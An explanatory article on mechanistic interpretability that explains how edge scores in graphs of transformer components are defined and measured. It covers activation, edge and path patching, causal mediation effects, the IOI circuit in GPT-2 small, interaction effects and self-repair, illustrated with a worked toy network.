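# Causal influence scores as edge weights in graphs of neural network components

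## What do the nodes and edges of such a graph stand for?

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small parts. Training sets the numbers that determine what each part does, so nobody has a description of how the finished network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work one out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

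Much of the work in this field represents the network as a graph. The nodes are components, the parts of the model that the researcher treats as single units. An edge is an arrow from an earlier component to a later one that reads its output. Most edges matter little for any one behaviour, so researchers give each edge a number, called an edge score, that measures its strength. These scores can measure quite different things from paper to paper, even when the graphs look similar.

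### Components and the residual stream

Most of these graphs describe transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a number called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. It has a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and one MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Researchers still often study it, largely because it is tiny by present standards, with about 124 million parameters.

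*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes the usual graph for a transformer language model. Its nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, plus input nodes for the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) and output nodes for the logits. The graph is directed and acyclic, which means that every edge points from input towards output and no path returns to its starting node.

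What makes the graph so dense is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put at the centre of their account of transformers. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. A component reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. No layer replaces the vector, so at any depth it is a plain sum:

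stream entering layer n = embedding + outputs of all heads and MLP blocks in the layers before n

A head in layer 10 therefore reads a sum that still includes the output of a head in layer 2. Elhage and colleagues multiply the weights with which the earlier layer writes by the weights with which the later one reads. They call the product a virtual weight, and it acts as a direct connection between the two layers. Each node in the graph so has an edge to every node downstream of it (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

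For GPT-2 small this comes to 32,491 edges. The total is far larger than the number of pairs of components because each head has three inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head draws from, and the value determines what it carries over. Each input to a head in layer 0 has one possible source, the embedding, while each input to a head in layer 11 has 144. In total, 31,320 edges run into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) still uses this graph to compare versions of GPT-2 small.

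An edge in this full graph means only that the later component *could* read the earlier one's output. A single head works in a small part of the stream, often 64 dimensions, and two heads can easily use unrelated directions. The graph still has an edge between them, but no information passes along it. GPT-2 also rescales the stream before each component reads it (a step called layer normalisation), so the weight of one term in the sum a component receives depends somewhat on all the other terms. Elhage and colleagues left this step out of the simplified models they analysed.

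The researcher chooses what the nodes stand for before measuring anything, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the query, key and value parts of each head, or individual neurons. A component can also have a separate node at every token position, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) connects with cases where the same component seems to do different jobs at different positions. Other researchers use features as nodes, meaning learned directions in the space of activations (the values that components take on a given input). They do this because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes an edge into it hard to interpret.

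The choice of nodes also changes what counts as a direct connection. Suppose component A affects the output both directly and through component B. A graph that includes both components has an edge from A to the output and a separate path through B. If the researcher leaves B out, the two routes merge into a single edge, whose score covers both.

### A task, a pair of inputs and a metric

Edge scores usually concern one behaviour at a time. The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find all the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues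 generated their sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects.

One sentence is not enough to find the components that carry out this recipe, because the model also registers that the text is English, that the next word should be a name, that "John" is a more common word than "Mary", and much else. To separate the behaviour from this background, researchers compare a clean input that elicits the behaviour with a corrupted input that is as similar as possible but does not elicit it. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". The sentence is still grammatical and still needs a name next, but no name occurs twice, and the model gives "Mary" and "John" about equal probability. The comparison excludes components that do the same thing on both prompts.

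Wang and colleagues corrupt a sentence by replacing the names with three unrelated random ones, while Elimadi swaps the two names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the researcher is studying how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name at all. An edge score therefore depends on both the model and the pair of inputs, and is hard to interpret if the pair isn't reported.

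Finally, the researcher chooses a metric, a single number computed from the model's output, and measures how it changes. For IOI, the metric is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Subtracting cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the model's general expectation of a name. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

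GPT-2 small scores lower on other measures of the same behaviour. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". Mueller and colleagues scored the model at 0.92 on their own IOI prompts when it had to generate its single most likely next token. The logit difference is useful here because it isolates the choice between two names from everything else that affects the next word. Tasks with many acceptable answers need another metric. For example, Hanna and colleagues use the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", take the total probability of the two-digit endings above 41, and subtract the total for the rest.

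### Three meanings of an edge score

Definitions of an edge tend to leave open what a number on it would measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes edges as directed connections that represent information flow or transformation between nodes, and Mueller and colleagues likewise speak of "abstract objects that reflect information flow". For an earlier component u and a later component v, at least three quantities fit that description:

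- **The effect of u on v's activation.** The researcher alters u and records how far v moves. The model's final answer does not enter into it.
- **The effect of u on the metric through v.** The researcher alters only what v receives from u, lets the rest of the model respond to the change in v, and records how far the metric moves.
- **A correlational score.** The researcher runs the model on many inputs, changes nothing inside it, and records how closely the activations of u and v vary together.

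Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of effect for a connection in the IOI work. A few "name mover" heads late in GPT-2 small attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 feed into the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced this input with its value from a corrupted prompt, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to "John", which is an effect on v's activation. The logit difference also fell, which is an effect on the metric through v. Both effects show that the connection matters, but they can't be put on one scale because one is a shift in attention and the other is a drop in logit difference.

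An edge can have a large direct weight but little effect on the model's output. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* decomposes a one-layer transformer into virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one unit on another. Among the weights that run from the token "IN" straight to the logits, the largest is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. A graph of direct weights would show this as the token's strongest connection. The same study also estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without each weight, averaged over about 537 million tokens. By this measure, the "utions" weight is about three orders of magnitude below the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths through the model suppress "utions" so strongly that the weight makes little difference.

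There are other such cases, since removing the least effective 70% of all the virtual weights worsened the model's prediction loss by only 0.01 nats. Sometimes, though, a weight's size was a good guide to its effect. A feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on the outputs one would expect, and those weights improved the predictions. A strong direct effect is thus some evidence that a connection matters to the output, but the output still has to be measured.

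Correlational scores go wrong in a different way, because two components can be active together without either influencing the other. Two of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small are in layer 9 and both copy the right name, so their activations probably rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. But heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can read the other's output, and any correlation would come from both responding to the same names in the same sentence. Correlational scores are much better at helping to rule an edge out than at establishing one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, researchers found many virtual weights that went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they joined were never active together. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka likewise separate methods that observe a network as it runs from those that intervene on it.

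Researchers usually use the scores to cut the graph down, whichever quantity they pick. The subgraph they keep as an account of how the model performs the task is called a circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition in finding circuits, describes the typical procedure as scoring all the nodes or edges and then selecting some of them. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's metric when everything outside it is patched (given values from another input) or ablated (set to a neutral value). The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of the 144 heads.

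### A small network with known wiring

Nobody can check an edge score in GPT-2 small against the truth, because nobody has a list of its true connections. A network small enough to work out by hand does not have this problem. The one used from here on has an input x, three components A, B and C, and an output y:

A = 2x

B = x

C = ReLU(A − 1)

y = 3C + B

ReLU is a function common in neural networks that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The output y serves as the metric. The clean input is x = 1 and the corrupted input is x = 0:

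| | x | A | B | C | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Corrupted input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas give the true edges. A and B take x as input, C takes A, and y takes B and C. There is no edge from B to C because B does not appear in C's formula. In a transformer, C would receive the sum of A and B from the residual stream, and only C's weights would determine whether B affected it.

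A good edge score should therefore separate A→C from B→C, which is a little harder than it looks in this network. B feeds y directly, so a measure of B's overall importance will be well above zero. B also rises with x, and so does C once x is large enough, so the two will tend to rise together across a range of inputs. But changing B while holding x and A fixed leaves C unchanged.

C stays at zero until A exceeds 1, so a small change in A changes C at some inputs but not at others. C is multiplied by 3 in y, so the effect of A on y through C is three times the effect of A on C.

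## How does an intervention measure the influence of one component on another?

The toy network's formulas show that C depends on A and not on B. Without the formulas, a researcher can run the network, overwrite one value partway through and measure how much the output changes. Interventional edge scores all come from experiments like this, but they differ in how much of the rest of the network may respond to the overwritten value, which affects what a score means.

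### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary for these experiments comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and through aspirin, and a doctor who wants to discourage aspirin needs to know how large each effect is.

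Let Z(x) be the amount of aspirin a patient takes under treatment x, and let Y(x, z) be the outcome under treatment x and aspirin intake z. For a change of treatment from x₀ to x₁, the effects are:

total effect = Y(x₁, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))

natural direct effect = Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))

natural indirect effect = Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have with it. "Natural" means that the aspirin intake is whatever it would have been for that patient, not a dose the experimenter picks for everyone. Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992, before it had that name, as the "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*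 (2015).

In medicine these quantities are hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Neural networks don't have this problem, because a researcher can run a model on the same sentence under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out when they brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

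Their case study was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which is about 93. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

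In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of single neurons summed to 4.0 on average, whereas setting all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. The effects of attention heads were much closer to additive. On a different set of prompts, the sum of the individual heads' effects was within about 11% of their joint effect in every version of GPT-2 tested.

In the toy network, let the clean input be x₀ = 1, the corrupted input be x₁ = 0 and the mediator be C. The total effect on y is 0 − 4 = −4. Setting x to 0 while holding C at 1 gives y = 3, so the direct effect is −1. Setting C to 0 while holding x at 1 gives y = 1, so the indirect effect is −3.

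The direct and indirect effects sum to the total here because y is the sum of its inputs from C and B. Pearl shows that this holds in linear models but not in general. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the two cure the patient only when taken together. Giving the drug cures the patient, yet its direct and indirect effects are both zero, because the direct effect is measured without the aspirin and the indirect effect without the drug.

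### Patching a whole component

Activation patching is the same experiment with a component of the model as the mediator. It takes three forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the model from input to output):

1. Run the model on the clean input and record the metric.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and store the activation of component u.
3. Run it on the clean input again, but overwrite u's activation with the stored value. Components before u keep their clean values, because nothing upstream of them has changed. Every component after u recomputes its output from whatever now reaches it.

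The score of u is the metric on the third pass minus the metric on the first, which is the natural indirect effect through u. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique, though some researchers use one or more of these names for a narrower procedure.

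In the toy network, patching A sets it to 0. This changes C to 0 but leaves B at 1, so y falls from 4 to 1 and A's score is −3. Patching C also gives a score of −3, and patching B gives −1.

These scores show that all three components matter, but not how they are connected. A and C might both score −3 because A acts through C, or because each feeds the output separately. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher has to change only what C receives from A.

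### Patching a single connection

Edge patching gives the corrupted value of u to one later component, v, while every other component still reads u's clean value. This is easy to do in a transformer because v reads a sum, and the researcher can swap one term of it:

patched input to v = clean stream at v − clean output of u + corrupted output of u

Everything before v, including u, keeps its clean value. The researcher then recomputes v from the patched input, along with everything that depends on v. If v is an attention head, the researcher can patch only its query, key or value input.

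Applied to the toy network's clean run, this gives the following scores:

| Edge patched | Value swapped in | C | y | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | A = 0 in C's input | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B→C | B = 0 in C's input | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A→output | A = 0 in the output's input | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B→output | B = 0 in the output's input | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C→output | C = 0 in the output's input | 1 | 1 | −3 |

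The scores recover the true wiring, and the score for B→C is exactly zero. The score for A→C would be −1 if the researcher had recorded C instead of y.

Wang and colleagues used a slightly different procedure, path patching, which they introduced in their work on IOI. It measures the effect of one attention head, the sender, on a chosen set of receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. There are four forward passes:

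1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store all activations.
2. Run it on the clean input and store all activations.
3. Run it on the clean input with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean output. MLP blocks and layer normalisation recompute. Record the value that each receiver would take in this altered stream.
4. Run it on the clean input once more with only the receivers set to the recorded values. The sender is back at its clean value, and everything after the receivers recomputes as usual.

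The score is the change in the metric between the clean run and the fourth pass. Freezing the other heads in the third pass blocks any route from the sender to a receiver through another head, but not routes through MLP blocks. A "direct" connection in the IOI work can therefore include an MLP block. In a graph where MLP blocks are nodes, the same route is two edges.

In the toy network, suppose that A is the sender and the output is the receiver. The connection scores 0 if C counts as a head, because C stays frozen at 1, and −3 if C counts as an MLP block, because C is recomputed as 0. Two papers can therefore report different scores for a connection between the same two heads and both be correct.

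### How path patching found the IOI connections

Wang and colleagues started at the logits of GPT-2 small and worked backwards. At each step they patched the connection from every earlier head into the heads they had already found, averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of sentences, and then looked at what the heads with large effects attended to.

Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in logit difference. These heads, called name movers, put an average of 59% of their attention on the indirect object ("Mary" in the standard example). Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large increase. These two heads, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, write in the direction opposite to the name they attend to.

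Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the name movers' attention to "Mary". They patched every earlier head into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that feed them, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching these heads shifts attention towards "John", so they must normally steer it away from that name, which is why they were named S-inhibition heads (S for subject). Wang and colleagues did not run the same test on the edges into the name movers' keys and values. They judged that the values mostly copy the input token, and that the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to hold much information about the task. The absence of these edges from the circuit is therefore weaker evidence of no influence than a measured score of zero would be.

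They also investigated what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the fourth word"). They patched the outputs of all four heads with values from sentences in which one signal was wrong and the other right:

| | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| **Original name** | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| **Random name** | 2.45 | −1.96 |
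| **Inverted name** | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are logit differences. The position matters more than the name, since inverting the position alone gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary", while inverting the name alone only halves the original difference in favor of "Mary". Wang and colleagues counted each signal as 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and a random name as 0. They found that 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name fits the table with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference. These are effects of whole head outputs, which reach every later component, so they are not scores for the edge into the name movers' queries.

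Further back, the S-inhibition heads depend mainly on their value inputs. Four heads had a significant effect there. Two attend from the second "John" to the first (duplicate token heads), and two attend to the word after the first "John" (induction heads, which usually serve to continue repeated text). The induction heads get their keys largely from heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token. The longest chain in the circuit is thus:

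previous token heads → keys of induction heads → values of S-inhibition heads → queries of name movers → logits

Wang and colleagues tested whether the position signal starts with the duplicate token and induction heads. When they patched these heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, it fell less than 8% as much. This is good evidence for that part of the chain, which predicts that only the change in position will matter.

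The main gap in the circuit is the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues did not include. Removing any one block other than the first left performance good, but removing all the blocks after the first left the model unable to perform the task. Some of the head-to-head connections may well depend on MLP blocks that the graph does not show.

### Direction, replacement value and metric

The same edge can get quite different scores depending on how the researcher sets up the experiment.

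Patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the clean value at that point is necessary for the behaviour, while patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether the clean value is sufficient to restore it. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these techniques for people outside the field, describes an experiment of the second type. The model runs on "The Colosseum is in", with one activation taken from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation was sufficient to change the city in that context. On the toy network, each effect has the same size in both directions but the opposite sign (+3 for A→C, 0 for B→C and +1 for B→output). The two directions can give very different results when several components do the same job.

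The replacement value matters just as much. Here is the edge A→C again, patched into the clean run with five different values:

| Replacement for A in C's input | Value | C | y | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its value on the corrupted input, x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Its value on another input, x = 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 | +6 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Its mean over the clean and corrupted inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
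| The constant that minimises the squared error in y over both inputs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Zero matches the corrupted value only because A happens to be 0 when x = 0. Setting A to its mean of 1 keeps C off for both inputs, even though C normally averages 0.5 over them. An optimised constant avoids this because it is chosen to account for how C responds. It gives the lowest score because it keeps the network as close to normal as any constant can.

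Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice in a real model. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, so zeroing the head can disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. To remove components when testing their circuit, they used mean ablation, which replaces an output with its average over a reference set. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would still indicate that some name occurs twice. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that every position kept its grammatical role.

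Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, compared replacement values on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually continues with a larger number. The model gave a probability of 88.1% to the next token being any number. Giving head 5.6 an input with random noise added lowered this to 82.5%, and doing the same for head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. Patching in the heads' outputs for a different number left it almost unchanged, at 88.0% and 88.3%. They suggest that these two heads help the model recognise that some number precedes the hyphen. Noise destroys this information, but a different number preserves it. The second experiment therefore suits a researcher who wants to know how the model uses the size of the number, but it would miss much of what the heads contribute.

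The score also depends on the metric. In the toy network, an edge score of −3 can also be expressed as a 75% fall in y, and the choice between absolute and percentage change matters when averaging scores from different prompts. Signed metrics can also hide effects, because an edge that raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest averages to zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures such as the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so effects cannot cancel, but it does not show whether the edge helps or hurts the right answer.

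Cancellation can also be useful. To study how a model answers "Which animal is bigger?", Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest adding the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger". Components that favour an animal merely because its name is common will then help on half the questions and hurt on the other half, so their effects will cancel in the average, while the effects of components that store facts about size will remain.

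### The cost in forward passes

Every experiment on the same pair of inputs can use the same clean and corrupted runs, so the amount of compute depends on the number of patched runs. Scoring every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small as a node takes 156 patched runs, or 158 forward passes including the clean and corrupted runs.

Scoring the 32,491 edges in the full graph takes one patched run per edge, or about 6.5 million runs over 200 pairs of inputs. Each patched run can take less computation than a full run because it can start at the later component instead of at the input. Path patching, as Wang and colleagues describe it, takes four passes for a single connection. Two of these can be shared across heads, so testing all 144 heads against one set of receivers takes 290 passes for each pair of inputs. Wang and colleagues kept the total manageable by testing only connections into heads they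 had already found. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm automates this kind of search.

Even with such reductions in computation, there are too many complete paths from input to output to measure them all. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP block or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or nearly 10¹⁷, paths over 12 layers, without counting each head's separate query, key and value inputs.

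### Scoring whole paths

Scores for paths are still useful because they can separate routes that an edge score combines. After edge patching, everything downstream of the later component recomputes, so the edge score covers every route from that component to the output. Suppose the toy network had another component, D = C, that also fed the output, so that y = 3C + B + D. Patching A→C would then change y by −4, but the edge score alone would not show that −3 came through A→C→output and −1 through A→C→D→output.

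Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For the original toy network, which has only two paths, this gives:

y = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + x₂

Here x₁ feeds the path through A and C, and x₂ feeds the path through B. Setting x₁ to 0 and leaving x₂ at 1 changes y by −3, while setting x₂ to 0 and leaving x₁ at 1 changes y by −1. Each change is a version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect. The path scores match the edge scores in this example because each edge lies on only one path.

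They use the method mainly to test hypotheses. Researchers name the paths they think matter and feed every other path a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change little. Their main test case was induction in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token that came before it. A head in the second layer then finds where the current token occurred earlier and copies what followed. The paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction loss, so a graph with only those edges would leave out most of that effect. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, paths that carry several recent tokens, and paths by which one head repeats earlier words raised the share explained to 73.5%.

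The researcher still has to propose the paths. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), describe a method that finds them automatically. It follows a change along one path and ignores everything outside it. At each component v on the path, it computes

change in output of v = v(clean input + incoming change) − v(clean input)

and passes the result only to the next component on the path. The last change goes into the final residual stream, from which the model computes its new logits. For x→A→C→output in the toy network, x changes by −1, A by −2, C by −1 and y by −3. Only the components on the path have to run, so scoring one path is cheap.

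In the path patching of Wang and colleagues, all components after the receiver respond to the change, so the score covers a set of paths that share a connection. Brunello and colleagues instead pass the change to one later component at a time. For a single path, this gives the same quantity that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define, and the main new contribution of Brunello and colleagues is the search.

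The search starts at the logits and extends paths backwards one component at a time, dropping any partial path whose effect is below a threshold. It assumes that extending a path never increases its effect. This seems reasonable for most paths, but it can fail when two extensions have large effects in opposite directions. The partial path they share may then score close to zero, and the search will drop both extensions.

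Brunello and colleagues tested the method on the IOI circuit and on the MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, it found 97.5% of the nodes in the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues but only 47.6% of the edges. The missing edges are not necessarily errors, because Wang and colleagues used a different definition of a direct connection.

MIB measures how far the behaviour of the selected circuits is from that of the full model, with zero as the best result:

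| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| IPE, path given the corrupted input | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Path scores do as well as edge patching on GPT-2 small, but only with the corrupted input as the replacement. Brunello and colleagues expected this, since the benchmark uses corrupted inputs to evaluate circuits. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, path scores do only moderately better than chance, and the replacement value makes almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the search found too few edges. Lowering the threshold would find more, but would increase the computation exponentially, and they consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

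The benchmark is also not well suited to testing path scores, because it accepts only one score per edge. Brunello and colleagues had to score each edge by adding up the scores of all the paths that use it. This combines paths that the method had separated, so the results are only weak evidence of whether the individual path scores are right.

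## When does a correct intervention give a misleading score?

Edge patching recovered the true wiring of the toy network, but that network is an easy case. Its output is 3C + B, so corrupting C lowers the output by 3 whatever the value of B. In a trained network, the effect of one component often depends on the state of others, so a researcher can measure every effect exactly and still misread the mechanism.

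### "Either" and "both"

Suppose that two components, p and q, both equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. Patching p alone has these effects on three possible outputs:

| Output | Fall after corrupting p in the clean run | Rise after restoring p in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| max(p, q) | 0 | 1 |
| min(p, q) | 1 | 0 |
| (p + q)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three outputs are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and q gets the same scores as p. With max(p, q), either component is enough to produce the 1, so corrupting one does nothing, while restoring one brings back the whole output. With min(p, q), the output needs both components, so corrupting one removes the whole output, while restoring one does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two cases as OR and AND gates.

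One number per edge cannot show whether an output needs either of its inputs or both. A researcher who only corrupts components would cut both edges into max(p, q), leaving the output with no inputs. A researcher who only restores them would give each edge the full effect, so the scores would add up to twice the total effect.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study the gap between the two directions, which they call the interaction:

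interaction = fall after corrupting − rise after restoring

This quantity is −1 for max(p, q), +1 for min(p, q) and 0 for the average. It is provably zero whenever the effect of a component and the effect of everything that bypasses it add, as in the toy network. Otherwise its size is at most the product of how far the component moves between the two inputs, how far the signals that bypass it move, and how sharply the metric curves between those values.

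Every head can be scored on the IOI task in two directions, by corrupting it in a clean run or by restoring it in a corrupted run. With corrupted prompts that used three unrelated names, the two rankings agreed only moderately in GPT-2 small (a rank correlation of 0.51) and barely at all in GPT-2 medium (0.15). In GPT-2 small, all nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads ranked in the top 26 when corrupted, but only one did when restored. This fits the IOI algorithm, which needs all its steps, so restoring one does little while the others are still missing.

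One remedy is to patch in both directions, which doubles the number of patched runs to 64,982 per pair of inputs for the edges of GPT-2 small. The researcher still can't tell from two scores per edge which other component is the substitute or the partner. Finding out requires patching edges together, and GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, before counting larger groups.

Using more similar inputs takes less compute and helps by shrinking the interaction. When the corrupted prompt merely swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92. But a swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the components that detect repetition behave much the same on both prompts. All four induction heads fell out of the top 26. The scores agreed better partly because the comparison no longer tested repetition detection.

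Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, whose wiring they know. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found virtually no interaction in 99 of 129 such transformers, so success on these networks is limited evidence that a method handles interactions.

### Components that compensate for a loss

Compensation by later components, known as self-repair, can make an important component look dispensable. The toy network shows how this works if it has one more component, R, that also feeds the output:

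R = 2 × ReLU(B − C)

y = 3C + B + R

R is 0 on both the clean and the corrupted input, so y is still 4 and 0. But corrupting A in the clean run now sets C to 0 and R to 2, so y falls only to 3 and A's score shrinks from −3 to −1. R scores 0 in both directions because its value is the same on both inputs. A list of component scores would understate A's influence and leave R out.

Edge patching does better here, since the edge C→R scores +2. But if there were two components like C, and R became active only when both were off, no single patch would reveal R.

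Wang and colleagues found self-repair in the IOI circuit, where other heads took over after they removed the name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the mean logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups were responsible for part of the repair.

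McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, similarly found that when they removed whole attention layers from a model that was recalling facts, the effect of another attention layer increased to compensate. This surprised them, because nobody ablates a model in normal use and a backup would seem to waste parameters. One possible explanation is that a component that looks like a backup on one pair of inputs has an ordinary job on others, as R does at x = 0.5, where C is 0 and R is 1.

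Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search to single heads and ordinary text. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect on it:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the output but removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in the later layers of many models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

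Rushing and Nanda attributed possibly 30% of self-repair to layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so layer normalisation then makes the other contributions larger. Some MLP neurons also contribute to self-repair, because they normally erase part of a head's output and erase less when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

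Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "repair" is the wrong word for how later components respond to an ablation. They studied how models from four families judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect. They moved these neurons in steps from their clean values to their values on the matching statement with the opposite answer. A spare component should stay flat and then switch on, but the later components they measured changed in nearly a straight line, and 52 of the 81 moved against the neurons that carried the answer. On this account, these components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and ablation removes what they oppose.

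The straight lines are good evidence for this account on that task. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well. In a smaller experiment on the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. But most of the evidence comes from one kind of question, and the components in that part of the study came from a list of components chosen for their links to words about truth and falsity.

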